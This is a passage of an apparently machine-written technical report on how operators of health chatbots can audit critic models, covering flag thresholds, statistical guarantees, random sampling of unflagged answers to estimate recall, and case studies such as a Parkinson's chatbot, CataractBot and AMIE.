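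The published failure rate of 0.38% is the three failures divided by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 456 that the classifier had already caught and 264 in which clinicians found no risk. But the study's methods define the rate as a share of the conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk. By that definition, it is 3 in 80, or 3.75%.

To check for risks the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or classifier's results. They found a suicide or self-harm risk in six. With the threshold at three votes, the judge had flagged all six and 5 of the other 594. Its false-flag rate was therefore 0.8%, about a sixth of the Mayo judge's. That low rate is why more than half of its flags (6 of 11) were correct even though only 1% of the conversations contained a risk.

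The recall figure is much less certain because it rests on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, so the sample contained no failures and can't show how reliably the judge would lead clinicians to one. Finding no failures in 600 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% (derived in the next section).

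Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold from one vote to three because the clinicians had too much to read. That change favours precision, although they describe the three-vote threshold as deliberately conservative, favouring recall over precision. The judge's prompt also pushed towards fewer flags by describing false positives as "deeply harmful", because a user who isn't suicidal may feel misunderstood. This is a good reason to be careful with a banner that the user sees, but a false flag in the audit only took up a clinician's time. The wording of a prompt can act as a second threshold, and here it seems to have been set for a purpose other than the audit.

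Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also supported a fifth author's research. The company benefits from a low failure rate, and outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are private for good reason. Hiding the judge's verdicts from the clinicians makes the random sample more trustworthy. But the results cover only suicide and self-harm, which are probably easier for a judge to recognise than a subtle medical error.

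### When a review is worth its cost

The Ash team set its threshold by how much its clinicians could read. An operator that can still decide how many clinicians to employ needs a way to tell which reviews are worth paying for. A simple rule is to flag an answer when:

chance of a fault × harm that a review would avert > cost of the review

Dividing both sides by the harm gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of the review / harm that a review would avert

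Suppose a review costs $10 in clinician time. If correcting a vague answer is worth $50, the operator should flag answers with more than a 20% chance of being vague. If reaching the pregnant woman before she takes more ibuprofen is worth $10,000, the threshold for dangerous advice in pregnancy is 0.1%. At a 2% chance of such advice, the expected benefit of a review is twenty times its cost, whereas the same chance of vagueness doesn't justify one.

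The dollar figures are invented, and people will disagree about how to value harm, but every threshold implies a valuation. An operator that flags only answers with at least a 20% chance of being faulty treats preventing a fault as worth no more than five reviews, even if the fault could put somebody in hospital.

A single threshold for all faults therefore works badly. If it is low enough to catch dangerous advice, clinicians will also have to read many slightly vague answers, and raising it to exclude those will let some dangerous answers through. A critic that rates severity separately, as the Mayo judge did, lets the operator set a different threshold for each level. If the critic runs four times on each answer, for example, one vote could be enough to flag a possible severe fault, while a minor one would need three. If an answer might have several faults, the operator can multiply the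 probability of each fault by its harm and add the results.

The harm in the rule is the harm that a review would prevent, which can be much less than the harm the fault could cause. If the woman has already taken the tablets, much of the review's value lies in stopping the chatbot from repeating the advice. Reviewing the first example of a new fault may therefore be more useful than reviewing the hundredth example of one that engineers are already fixing.

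The rule also needs a probability, and a vote count can't be used as one, since three votes out of four don't mean a 75% chance of a fault. In the Ash random sample, three or more votes meant a 55% chance that clinicians would confirm a risk. An operator can estimate the probability for each score by having clinicians review some answers at each score, but it has to repeat the review if the chatbot gets better or worse, because precision changes with the prevalence of faults.

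The decision to move a threshold should depend on the chance of a fault among the answers just above or below it, not the average across all flags. In September, 16% of the Ash reviews confirmed a risk, but the Ash team had to decide whether to keep reviewing conversations with one or two votes. None of those 318 was a failure, which puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.94%. Even at that limit, it would take about 106 reviews to find one failure. Many people would say that averting a failure is worth that much work when the risk is suicide.

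If the number of reviews is fixed, the operator can rank answers by the chance of a fault times the harm a review would avert, divided by the cost of the review, and have clinicians start at the top. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers about company finances and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Their formula multiplies the risk of an error by the error's severity and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of the review, which was the same for every answer.

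When reviewers could check 144 answers, ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and the fuller formula selected 144. However, 102 of the wrong answers chosen by the formula could be fixed from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

The test shows that two rankings can find the same number of errors while the reviews differ in how much good they do. But Park and colleagues decided in advance how fixable each type of error was, which almost guaranteed a gain. The formula also left more of the severe errors unread, because the researchers had classed those as hard to fix. A health service should be wary of copying that, because a clinician can still phone the patient even if a dangerous answer may be hard to rewrite.

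### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The cost rule depends on estimates of harm that many operators will struggle to make. Some researchers instead set the threshold so that a chosen error rate stays below a target, with a mathematical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to judges that predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. A cheaper judge gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger model. On one set of comparisons, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people while giving a verdict on almost 80% of cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a related method that narrows several answers to a shortlist and picks a winner only if it can certify the choice.

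Badshah and colleagues extended the idea to judges that decide whether a single answer is correct, which is closer to a critic's job. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review, though no people reviewed cases in the study. On four sets of general-knowledge questions, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stayed at or below the target in every test. But with a strict target of 5%, the judge gave a verdict on at most 21% of the answers in the easiest set and about 2% or fewer in the two hardest.

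The closest medical example is Bedi and colleagues' system for checking summaries of patients' records. They collected documents in which the unsupported sentences were already known, then tried different thresholds on them. If n is the number of documents and k is the number with at least one unsupported sentence that the system failed to flag, a threshold is acceptable when:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

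With 350 documents and a target of 15%, the system may miss something in at most 51 of them. The calculation adds 1 to both numbers, giving 52 out of 351, or 14.8%, because the system might also miss something in the next document. Among the thresholds that meet this limit, the team uses the one that produces the fewest flags.

At that target, the system flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences, depending on the type of document, and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. On a small set labelled by clinicians, it caught 73 of 83 (88%). Other detectors, at their usual threshold of 0.5, exceeded the 15% limit in five of seven tests.

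Omissions were again much harder to catch. To keep the average share of missed omissions below 15%, clinicians would have had to read between 26% and 72% of the sentences in the original records. A guarantee limits the errors but not the workload, because if the scores barely separate good from bad, the threshold has to move until the system flags almost everything. One small model met the target for unsupported sentences only by flagging every sentence.

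The operator of a health chatbot can't simply copy these targets. Bedi and colleagues limit the share of all documents with a missed fault, and Badshah and colleagues limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. At Flo Health's error rate, a critic that never flagged anything would have met a 5% target of either kind without catching any errors.

The operator needs a guarantee about recall instead. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes such a guarantee for detecting made-up answers to short questions. Its method sets the threshold using only answers known to be wrong. For the 47 inaccurate Flo dialogues and a recall target of 90%, the inequality above becomes (k + 1) / 48 ≤ 0.10, so the critic may miss at most three. A target of 99% would require at least 99 known inaccurate dialogues, even if the critic missed none. At Flo's error rate,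 clinicians would have to read about 11,000 dialogues to find that many.

Kotte sets out a limit that applies to any method of this kind. If a model's error rate is μ and the target α is lower, the model has to abstain on at least this share of cases:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The Mayo judge's verdict was wrong in 85 of 1,285 interactions, or 6.6%. Reducing the error rate among its remaining verdicts to 2% would require sending at least 4.7% of the interactions to a physician. That minimum assumes the judge was wrong in every interaction sent. In practice, a judge also has low confidence in many correct verdicts, so the real percentage would be higher.

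All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, they missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. Flo Health made this kind of change when it moved from staff-written examples to real users, so a threshold set on the Stage 1 examples would have carried no guarantee in Stage 4.

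## Measuring what the critic lets through

In routine use, clinicians read only the flagged answers, so they can measure the critic's precision but not its recall, which the calculations in the last section assumed was known.

### Why the flags can't reveal recall

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no analysis of the flagged items can show how many were missed. Their proof covers any system that picks items for people to review, such as a search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Suppose two chatbots have identical flagged answers, but the unflagged answers are all acceptable for one and all faulty for the other. An operator who reads only the flagged answers can't tell the two apart, so any guaranteed upper limit on missed faults has to allow for the second case. That case is implausible, but the flagged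 answers also can't rule out less extreme ones, where only some of the unflagged answers are faulty.

Reading a sample of unflagged answers helps only if the operator scales up the result to all unflagged answers. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a cancer scan for 500 people. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Based on the biopsies alone, the scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the biopsies covered three-quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. Scaling up the biopsy results to all 500 people gives about 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, a recall of 57%.

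An operator would introduce what medical researchers call verification bias by having clinicians read every flagged answer but only a tenth of the others, and then calculating recall from just the faults they found.

Clinicians can estimate how many problems the critic misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged answers and scaling up the number they find. Ideally, they don't know the critic's verdict, because a reader who expects an acceptable answer may read less carefully. The Ash team's random sample met this condition.

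### The Parkinson's chatbot

A German study published in September 2026, *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues), shows how much a random sample can change an evaluation's findings. It examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of public use of the chatbot jAImes, between November 2025 and March 2026. The chatbot answers questions about Parkinson's disease on the website of Parkinson Stiftung, a patient foundation. One model replied to users, and another wrote summaries from a library of 221 approved documents. The chatbot's instructions prohibited it from giving diagnoses, doses or treatment changes, and required it to direct suicidal users to emergency services.

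Lange and colleagues call their checking procedure CARE-LLM. It has four parts:

- A language model rates every conversation and recommends some for human review.
- Clinicians review those conversations.
- Clinicians also read a random sample of the conversations that the model rated good.
- The team sorts the confirmed failures by type and fixes the cause of each type.

The chatbot did not use the rating model, Mistral Medium, although a smaller model from the same company wrote the chatbot's summaries. Mistral Medium rated 1,803 conversations good, 224 partially adequate and 8 inadequate. The review then narrowed the conversations in several steps.

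| Step | Conversations |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 2,035 |
| Flagged by the model | 212 |
| Reviewed, including 12 more with negative user feedback | 224 |
| Sent to specialists | 45 |
| Confirmed as critical | 5 |

Three of the five critical conversations involved suicidal users. The chatbot gave two of them emergency contacts but didn't follow its crisis protocol closely enough. It offered no crisis contacts to the third, who had recently received a Parkinson's diagnosis. In the fourth conversation, the chatbot gave wrong information about a clinical trial. In the fifth, an apparent attempt to manipulate the chatbot triggered a content filter that cut off the exchange.

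Without the third part of the procedure, the foundation would have known of five critical conversations in four months. But two neurologists also read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the model had rated good, and confirmed critical errors in four. All four were knowledge errors about medicines. The chatbot had:

- recommended memantine inappropriately for Parkinson's disease dementia
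- misstated how long slow-release levodopa works
- suggested amantadine for tremor, although it isn't a first-line treatment
- confused a levodopa preparation with selegiline, a different drug

Lange and colleagues write that all four conversations would have gone undetected without the sample. Negative feedback would have sent them to review, so the users probably hadn't complained. A patient who can't tell that a drug recommendation is wrong has no reason to complain about it.

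If 4% of all 1,803 "good" conversations contained a critical error, that would be about 72 conversations, compared with the five that the team found through flags and feedback. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%, or 29 to 177 conversations. Even 29 would be almost six times the five they found.

Lange and colleagues warn that the two counts can't be combined into one overall rate of critical events, so 5 out of 77 doesn't measure recall. The specialists read every conversation in the random sample but only 45 of the 224 in the other group, because one author had first set aside those that seemed to have only non-critical gaps. That screening could have excluded a serious drug error. The model also rated 232 conversations as less than good but flagged only 212, so at least 20 were neither flagged nor eligible for the sample.

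The model seems to have been much worse at finding wrong drug information than at finding crises. It flagged no confirmed drug errors, and the only knowledge error that reached the specialists was one the user had complained about. However, the sample is too small to show that the model caught most of the mishandled crises.

The chatbot's developer and the foundation's president are among the authors, but neither helped decide which conversations were critical, and the finding is unflattering to both. A greater weakness is that the two neurologists read separate halves of the sample, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

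### How many clean readings are enough

The 100 "good" conversations contained no mishandled crises, but there could still be some among the other 1,703. If a share p of the unflagged answers is faulty, the chance that n random readings are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

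p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. For the Parkinson's sample, the upper limit is 3%, so up to 54 of the "good" conversations could contain a mishandled crisis. The same rule gives the 0.5% upper limit for the 600 Ash conversations.

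The exact formula gives the number of clean readings needed for each limit. The first four rows come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the last uses the same formula.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean readings needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row applies when a good critic checks a good chatbot. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are faulty, and the critic flags 90% of the faulty answers and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 585 answers and passes 9,415, of which 10, or about 1 in 1,000, are faulty. Clinicians would need to read around 3,000 passed answers and find no faults to rule out a higher rate.

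Finding no faults in a smaller sample may not prove much. If reviewers read 300 unflagged answers and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 1%, which would allow 94 missed faults among the 9,415 unflagged answers. The critic caught 90 faults, so its recall could be as low as 49%.

Reading 3,000 unflagged answers can show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only if none of them is faulty. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size contains three faults on average and has none only one time in twenty. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the sample has no faults about three times in four. So a critic will usually pass this test only if its true fault rate is well below 1 in 1,000. Finding one fault in a sample of n answers raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n.

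Flo Health plans to review at most 50 random dialogues a week. At that rate, 3,000 readings would take 60 weeks, and the chatbot or its rules would almost certainly change in the meantime. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged answers is faulty, reviewers would find a missed fault about once every 20 weeks. The same sample could rule out a 1% rate in six weeks, so it can detect a badly failing critic but is too slow to confirm that a critic is very good.

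Auditors can't avoid most of this work by choosing items more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of readings needed to rule out a given number of missed faults grows in proportion to the number of unflagged items. This holds even if auditors can read every flagged item and choose each new item based on the earlier ones. If the guarantee has to hold wherever the faults are, the number of readings simple random sampling needs is within a constant factor of what the best possible method needs.

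### Estimating recall

Clinicians will often find a few faults in the sample, and the operator can then estimate recall:

recall = faults among flags / (faults among flags + unflagged answers × faulty share of the sample)

Suppose the invented table near the start of this report covered 10,000 answers instead of 1,000. The critic flags 1,140 answers, of which 160 are faulty, and misses 40 faulty answers among the other 8,860, so its true recall is 80%. Clinicians read every flagged answer and a random sample of 500 unflagged ones. The recall estimate depends heavily on how many of the 40 missed answers are in that sample.

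| Faults in the sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 23% |
| 2 | 35 | 82% | 27% |
| 3 | 53 | 75% | 21% |
| 4 | 71 | 69% | 11% |

The operator therefore has to report a range. If clinicians find two faults, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 56% to 97%. In one audit in ten, clinicians find no faults and estimate recall at 100%, even though the critic misses a fifth of all faults.

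Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer reported a recall of 100% after correcting for verification bias. The researchers had used the reference method on only 122 of the 435 participants and found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have cut the corrected recall to 70%.

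Reading more answers narrows the range slowly. To find 20 of the 40 missed faults, clinicians would have to read about half of the unflagged answers. An operator can also combine samples from several months, as long as the chatbot, the critic and the users' questions have stayed much the same.

### Reading more where faults are likely

Random sampling is inefficient when faults are rare, because most of the sampled answers are acceptable. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) discusses two alternatives. One divides the items into groups and samples each group separately, and the other gives likely errors a higher chance of selection. The ideal sample would consist entirely of errors, but the operator would already have to know which answers are wrong to draw it.

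The critic's score can serve as a rough guide to which unflagged answers clinicians should read. Suppose 860 of the 8,860 unflagged answers fell just short of the threshold, for example with one vote when a flag needs three, and that these contain 30 of the 40 missed faults. If clinicians read 250 of these answers and 250 of the other 8,000, they would find about nine faults. A simple random sample of 500 would contain about two.

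The operator must then multiply each group's fault rate by the group's size. Without this step, an operator who found nine faults in 500 answers would estimate that 1.8% of unflagged answers are faulty, four times the true rate.

Finding four times as many faults gives engineers many more examples to work with, but it reduces the typical error in the estimated number of misses only from about 26 to 20. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 8,000 answers that the critic passed confidently, where each extra fault in the sample adds 32 to the estimate.

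In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sampling on multiple-choice questions. They grouped a model's answers by how confident the model was and estimated its accuracy from 200 checked answers. When they checked more answers in the larger groups, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the error of about 2.8 points that the standard formula gives for a simple random sample. When they checked the same number in each group, the error was 4.6 points, because small groups took up too many of the checks. The confidence scores didn't have to be accurate, because they were only used to form the groups.

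An operator can also sample by topic. All four errors in the Parkinson's sample concerned medicines, and about 46% of the conversations touched on medicines. A second audit could draw mostly on those conversations and would probably find more errors per reading. It should still include some of the rest, since four errors are too few to show that the other topics are safe. An operator that samples near the threshold should also keep reading some answers that the critic passed with scores far from it, because the kinds of error the critic can't detect are most likely to be there.

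### Correcting the critic's own count

Some operators may want to use the critic's flags to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. The raw flag rate is misleading because it includes false flags and leaves out missed faults. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both by using a small set of answers that people have also labelled. In this report's terms, their formula is:

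prevalence = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

The Mayo Clinic judge has a recall of 90.2% and a false-flag rate of 5.4%. If it flagged 10% of a new batch of answers, the corrected estimate of the share that were faulty would be 5.4%. The formula still works if faults become more or less common, as long as the judge's recall and false-flag rate stay the same. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both rates. In one of their examples, the interval was roughly ten percentage points wide with about 200 human labels.

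That is far too wide for a chatbot with a 1% fault rate. When faults are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-flag rate can greatly change the estimated prevalence. At Flo Health's prevalence of 0.9%, the Mayo judge would flag about 6.2% of answers. Assuming a false-flag rate of 6% instead of 5% would then lower the operator's estimate of prevalence from 1.4% to 0.2%.

A very small set of labels may not allow any correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates corrections with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of 2,000 items, so its smallest set has 20 labels. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty answers about four times in five, leaving no way to estimate the critic's recall.

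Choi and colleagues worked out when a judge saves human labels compared with simply reading random answers. Writing p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-flag rate, their ratio becomes:

p(1 − p)(r − f)² / [(1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) + p√(r(1 − r))]²

The judge saves human labels only when the ratio is above 1. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of model and judge in the main test exceeded 1, and none did in a second test with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but the ratio was only 0.25, so using it would have required four times as many human labels as doing without it. The formula assumes that judging costs nothing and that people can easily find enough correct and incorrect answers to label, so the true savings would be smaller.

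For the Mayo judge, the ratio is about 2.4 at the 28% fault rate that physicians measured, so calibrating the judge takes fewer labels than reading randomly chosen answers. If the chatbot's fault rate were 1%, the ratio would drop to 0.14, and calibrating the judge would take about seven times as many labels as random reading.

When faults are rare, sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately, as in the recall estimate above, gives a more precise estimate of the total number of faults than sampling all answers at random. If 100 of 10,000 answers were faulty, the Mayo judge would flag about 624. Reading all of those and 500 random unflagged answers would give an estimate with a typical error of about 13 faults, compared with about 28 if the same number of answers were chosen at random from all 10,000.

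### Testing again after a change

A steady flag rate doesn't show that the critic is still working. In the table of 1,000 answers, the critic flags 16 of the 20 faulty answers and 98 of the 980 acceptable ones, for a total of 114. If an update makes the chatbot get 20 more answers wrong in a way that the critic can't detect, the critic will treat these like acceptable answers and flag two of them. It will then flag 18 of the 40 faulty answers and 96 of the 960 acceptable ones. Recall will have fallen from 80% to 45%, but the total will still be 114.

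In the Parkinson's study, the monthly share of flagged conversations stayed between 8.0% and 11.6%. Lange and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the chatbot's quality was stable. The flagging model had also been missing critical errors since the first month.

How much retesting is needed depends on what has changed. If the operator changes only the critic's model, prompt or threshold, it can test the new version on answers that clinicians have already labelled. If the chatbot changes, clinicians have to read new answers, because it might no longer give the old ones. If new rules change what counts as a fault, clinicians may also need to revise some of the old labels.

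A provider's update can change a judge without notice. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items and regularly having the current judge rescore some of them. The items and labels never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the judge. If the scores of new answers drop at about the same time, the system attributes the drop to the judge rather than the product.

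Li tested the method on general chatbot answers and then on summaries, but not on medical advice. In the first test, it detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, running a standard significance test each time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repeated test is another chance for error. Li's method uses a statistic that stays valid however often the operator checks it.

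A fixed set of labelled answers can't reveal new kinds of fault, since it contains only old answers. It also stops being a fair test once the team has used it to improve the critic. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the guarantee on missed faults then no longer holds, because the team has fitted the new version to the errors it is supposed to find. The team can still use those labels to improve the critic, but it needs new ones for the next test.

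The Parkinson's team rewrote the crisis protocol in March 2026 and repeated the conversation in which the chatbot had offered a suicidal user no help. This time the chatbot followed the protocol. Lange and colleagues conclude only that they fixed that specific failure, because they had also changed other parts of the system, including the model that writes from the approved documents. The 4% figure therefore describes a version of the chatbot that is no longer in use, and estimating the rate for the current version would require a new sample.

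## Reviewing the flagged answers compared with reading everything

A critic model spares clinicians most of the reading, but it misses some faults. To decide whether the time saved justifies the missed faults, an operator needs to know what clinicians would find if they read everything. Clinicians have reviewed every answer from a few health chatbots. They seldom found anything dangerous, and some struggled to keep up even when there was little to read.

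### Four chatbots under full review

Patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore can ask a chatbot called *CataractBot* about their cataract surgery over WhatsApp (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). The bot replies within about ten seconds, using documents that hospital staff have approved, and labels the reply as unverified. It then sends the exchange to the operating doctor, or to a patient coordinator if the question is about something like scheduling. The reviewer clicks a button to confirm that the answer is accurate and complete, or rejects it and types a correction, which the bot uses to write a new reply. The designers kept approval to one click because the doctors may see about 50 patients and perform about 10 operations in a day.

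*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed the service for 24 weeks, during which 318 patients and companions sent it 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers and corrected 18.06% of them, far more than the 0.9% of dialogues that clinicians faulted at Flo Health. But most of the corrections did not fix errors. Nearly half of the answers that reviewers rejected were some version of "I don't know", and about three-quarters of the corrections added information. Only about 8% of the medical corrections changed a fact, which is at most about 25 answers, and many of those changes reflected one doctor's preference.

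The reviewers took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer. The bot also sent more than half of the medical questions to a second doctor because the first hadn't responded within three hours. Reviewers never verified about 8% of the answers. Most of these were answers to logistical questions, such as the time of an operation, which patients asked repeatedly on the day before surgery. In about 18 cases, a reviewer rejected the answer and the patient was told to wait for a better one, but the reviewer never supplied a correction.

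These delays arose even though the bot sent its seven reviewers only about 75 answers a week, or about 11 each. At three minutes per answer, the whole team would have needed less than four hours a week. The doctors lacked free moments during the day more than they lacked total hours, so a critic would not have helped much.

Alan, a French health insurer, had an easier starting point because its general practitioners (GPs) already staffed a medical chat service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes three weeks in which a chatbot called Mo handled some of the conversations. A GP had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message or take over at any time. At the end, the GP read the whole conversation and wrote to the patient. The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid 3. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies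 in one of the 298 completed conversations.

Mo usually replied within seconds, so a patient could have read a bad message up to 15 minutes before a GP hid it. GPs in the comparison group took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply. Lizée and colleagues don't report how long the GPs spent reviewing, so it is unclear whether Mo saved them any work. Most of the authors are Alan employees with stock options, and the GPs who rated the messages knew that Mo had written them.

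Staff also read everything in the clinical trial of Therabot, the therapy chatbot. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, trained staff checked the replies after users received them and contacted users to correct mistakes. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson, one of the lead researchers, personally monitored all the messages.

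A summary from the research centre behind the trial, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, lists 13 corrections of inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts. The average user sent 260 messages, so the roughly 100 active users sent about 26,000, and staff corrected about one reply in every 2,000. At one minute per exchange, reading them all would have taken more than 430 hours.

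Google's clinic study of AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before an appointment, had the closest supervision of the four. The results appeared in The Lancet in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. According to the earlier preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, one of seven physicians watched each of the 100 chats live over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, was distressed by the AI, asked to stop, or might come to clinical harm. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

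The physicians never stopped a chat. According to the preprint, they made remarks to three patients, for example to correct AMIE's claim that an operation the patient had already had was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, so it avoided some of the riskiest conversations. It also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

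| Chatbot | Who read the answers | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CataractBot | 5 doctors and 2 coordinators | After sending, 160 minutes on average | Corrected 18% of answers |
| Mo | Alan's GPs | Within 15 minutes of sending | Rated 45 of 1,265 messages poor and hid 3 |
| Therabot | Trained staff | After sending | Corrected 13 replies and intervened 15 times for safety |
| AMIE | 7 physicians | Live | Stopped none of 100 chats and commented in 3 to 6 |

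CataractBot reviewers stepped in when an answer was incomplete, while AMIE supervisors did so only when something looked dangerous or plainly wrong, so the last column can't be used to rank the chatbots by safety. It does suggest that a reviewer of a well-restricted chatbot will spend nearly all their time reading answers that need no urgent action.

This level of supervision is unusual. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. In a few, people reviewed flagged content. One pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, had an automatic alert for users who might be at risk. The alert went off for 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every case within two hours, much faster than CataractBot's reviewers, and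 found that none needed outreach. These results don't show whether the alert missed anyone.

### Clinicians miss faults and disagree about them

Reviewers who read every answer can still miss mistakes. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had people check hundreds of answers from three chatbots. Ballon reports in *AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who’s Checking Whether It’s Safe?* that the first reviewers often missed real mistakes that other reviewers, medical experts and professional fact-checkers later caught. The experts also disagreed about whether some statements were wrong. When the researchers added a chatbot as another reviewer, it found more possible errors than the people had, but it missed some that they had caught.

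If a critic correctly flags a mistake that the clinicians overlooked, the flag counts as false against the reference standard. If the critic and the clinicians both overlook a mistake, it doesn't appear in the figures, and the critic's recall looks better than it is. Ballon's article gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how large either effect is.

The reference standards in most published research are also weak. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers to health questions. In 22 of them, only one or two people judged the answers. Five studies didn't define what they were measuring, and only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm. The limitation the studies reported most often was that the judgments were subjective.

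*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lagos, measured how far clinicians agree on safety. Thirty-six doctors, nurses and community health workers answered 15 common questions, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Three physicians and a nurse rated the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

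Safety had the lowest kappa of the six qualities, at 0.50 for answers written with ChatGPT and 0.44 for those written without it. Completeness reached 0.71 and 0.66. Researchers conventionally call values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", which sounds better than it is when faults are rare. Suppose two clinicians each fault a share p of all answers. If one of them faults an answer, the chance that the other does too is:

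κ + (1 − κ) × p

If two clinicians each fault 1% of answers and agree with a kappa of 0.50, the second will fault 50.5% of the answers the first faulted. That would be the second clinician's recall if we scored them like a critic, using the first as the reference standard. The Mayo Clinic judge's recall was 90%, but it was measured against a more reliable standard, because two physicians had read each answer and settled their differences.

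The Lagos figures may overstate how much the clinicians disagreed. Fleiss' kappa normally counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5, and most of the safety ratings were 4 or 5. The clinicians might have agreed more if they had been asked only whether an answer was safe. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat one clinician's verdict as the truth, especially for the few answers that determine a critic's measured recall.

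Nobody settled such differences for CataractBot. One doctor approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, another changed it to two weeks, and both versions ended up in the approved documents. The bot then gave "10 days" to some patients, "2 weeks" to others and sometimes "10-14 days", while the doctors kept correcting it according to their own views. A critic tuned on these corrections would learn contradictory rules.

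### What the flags do to a reviewer's attention

Reviewers may also rely too much on the machine they are checking, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians replied to patients' messages using drafts from a language model, a few of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, even though they had reason to read carefully because the replies were supposed to be their own.

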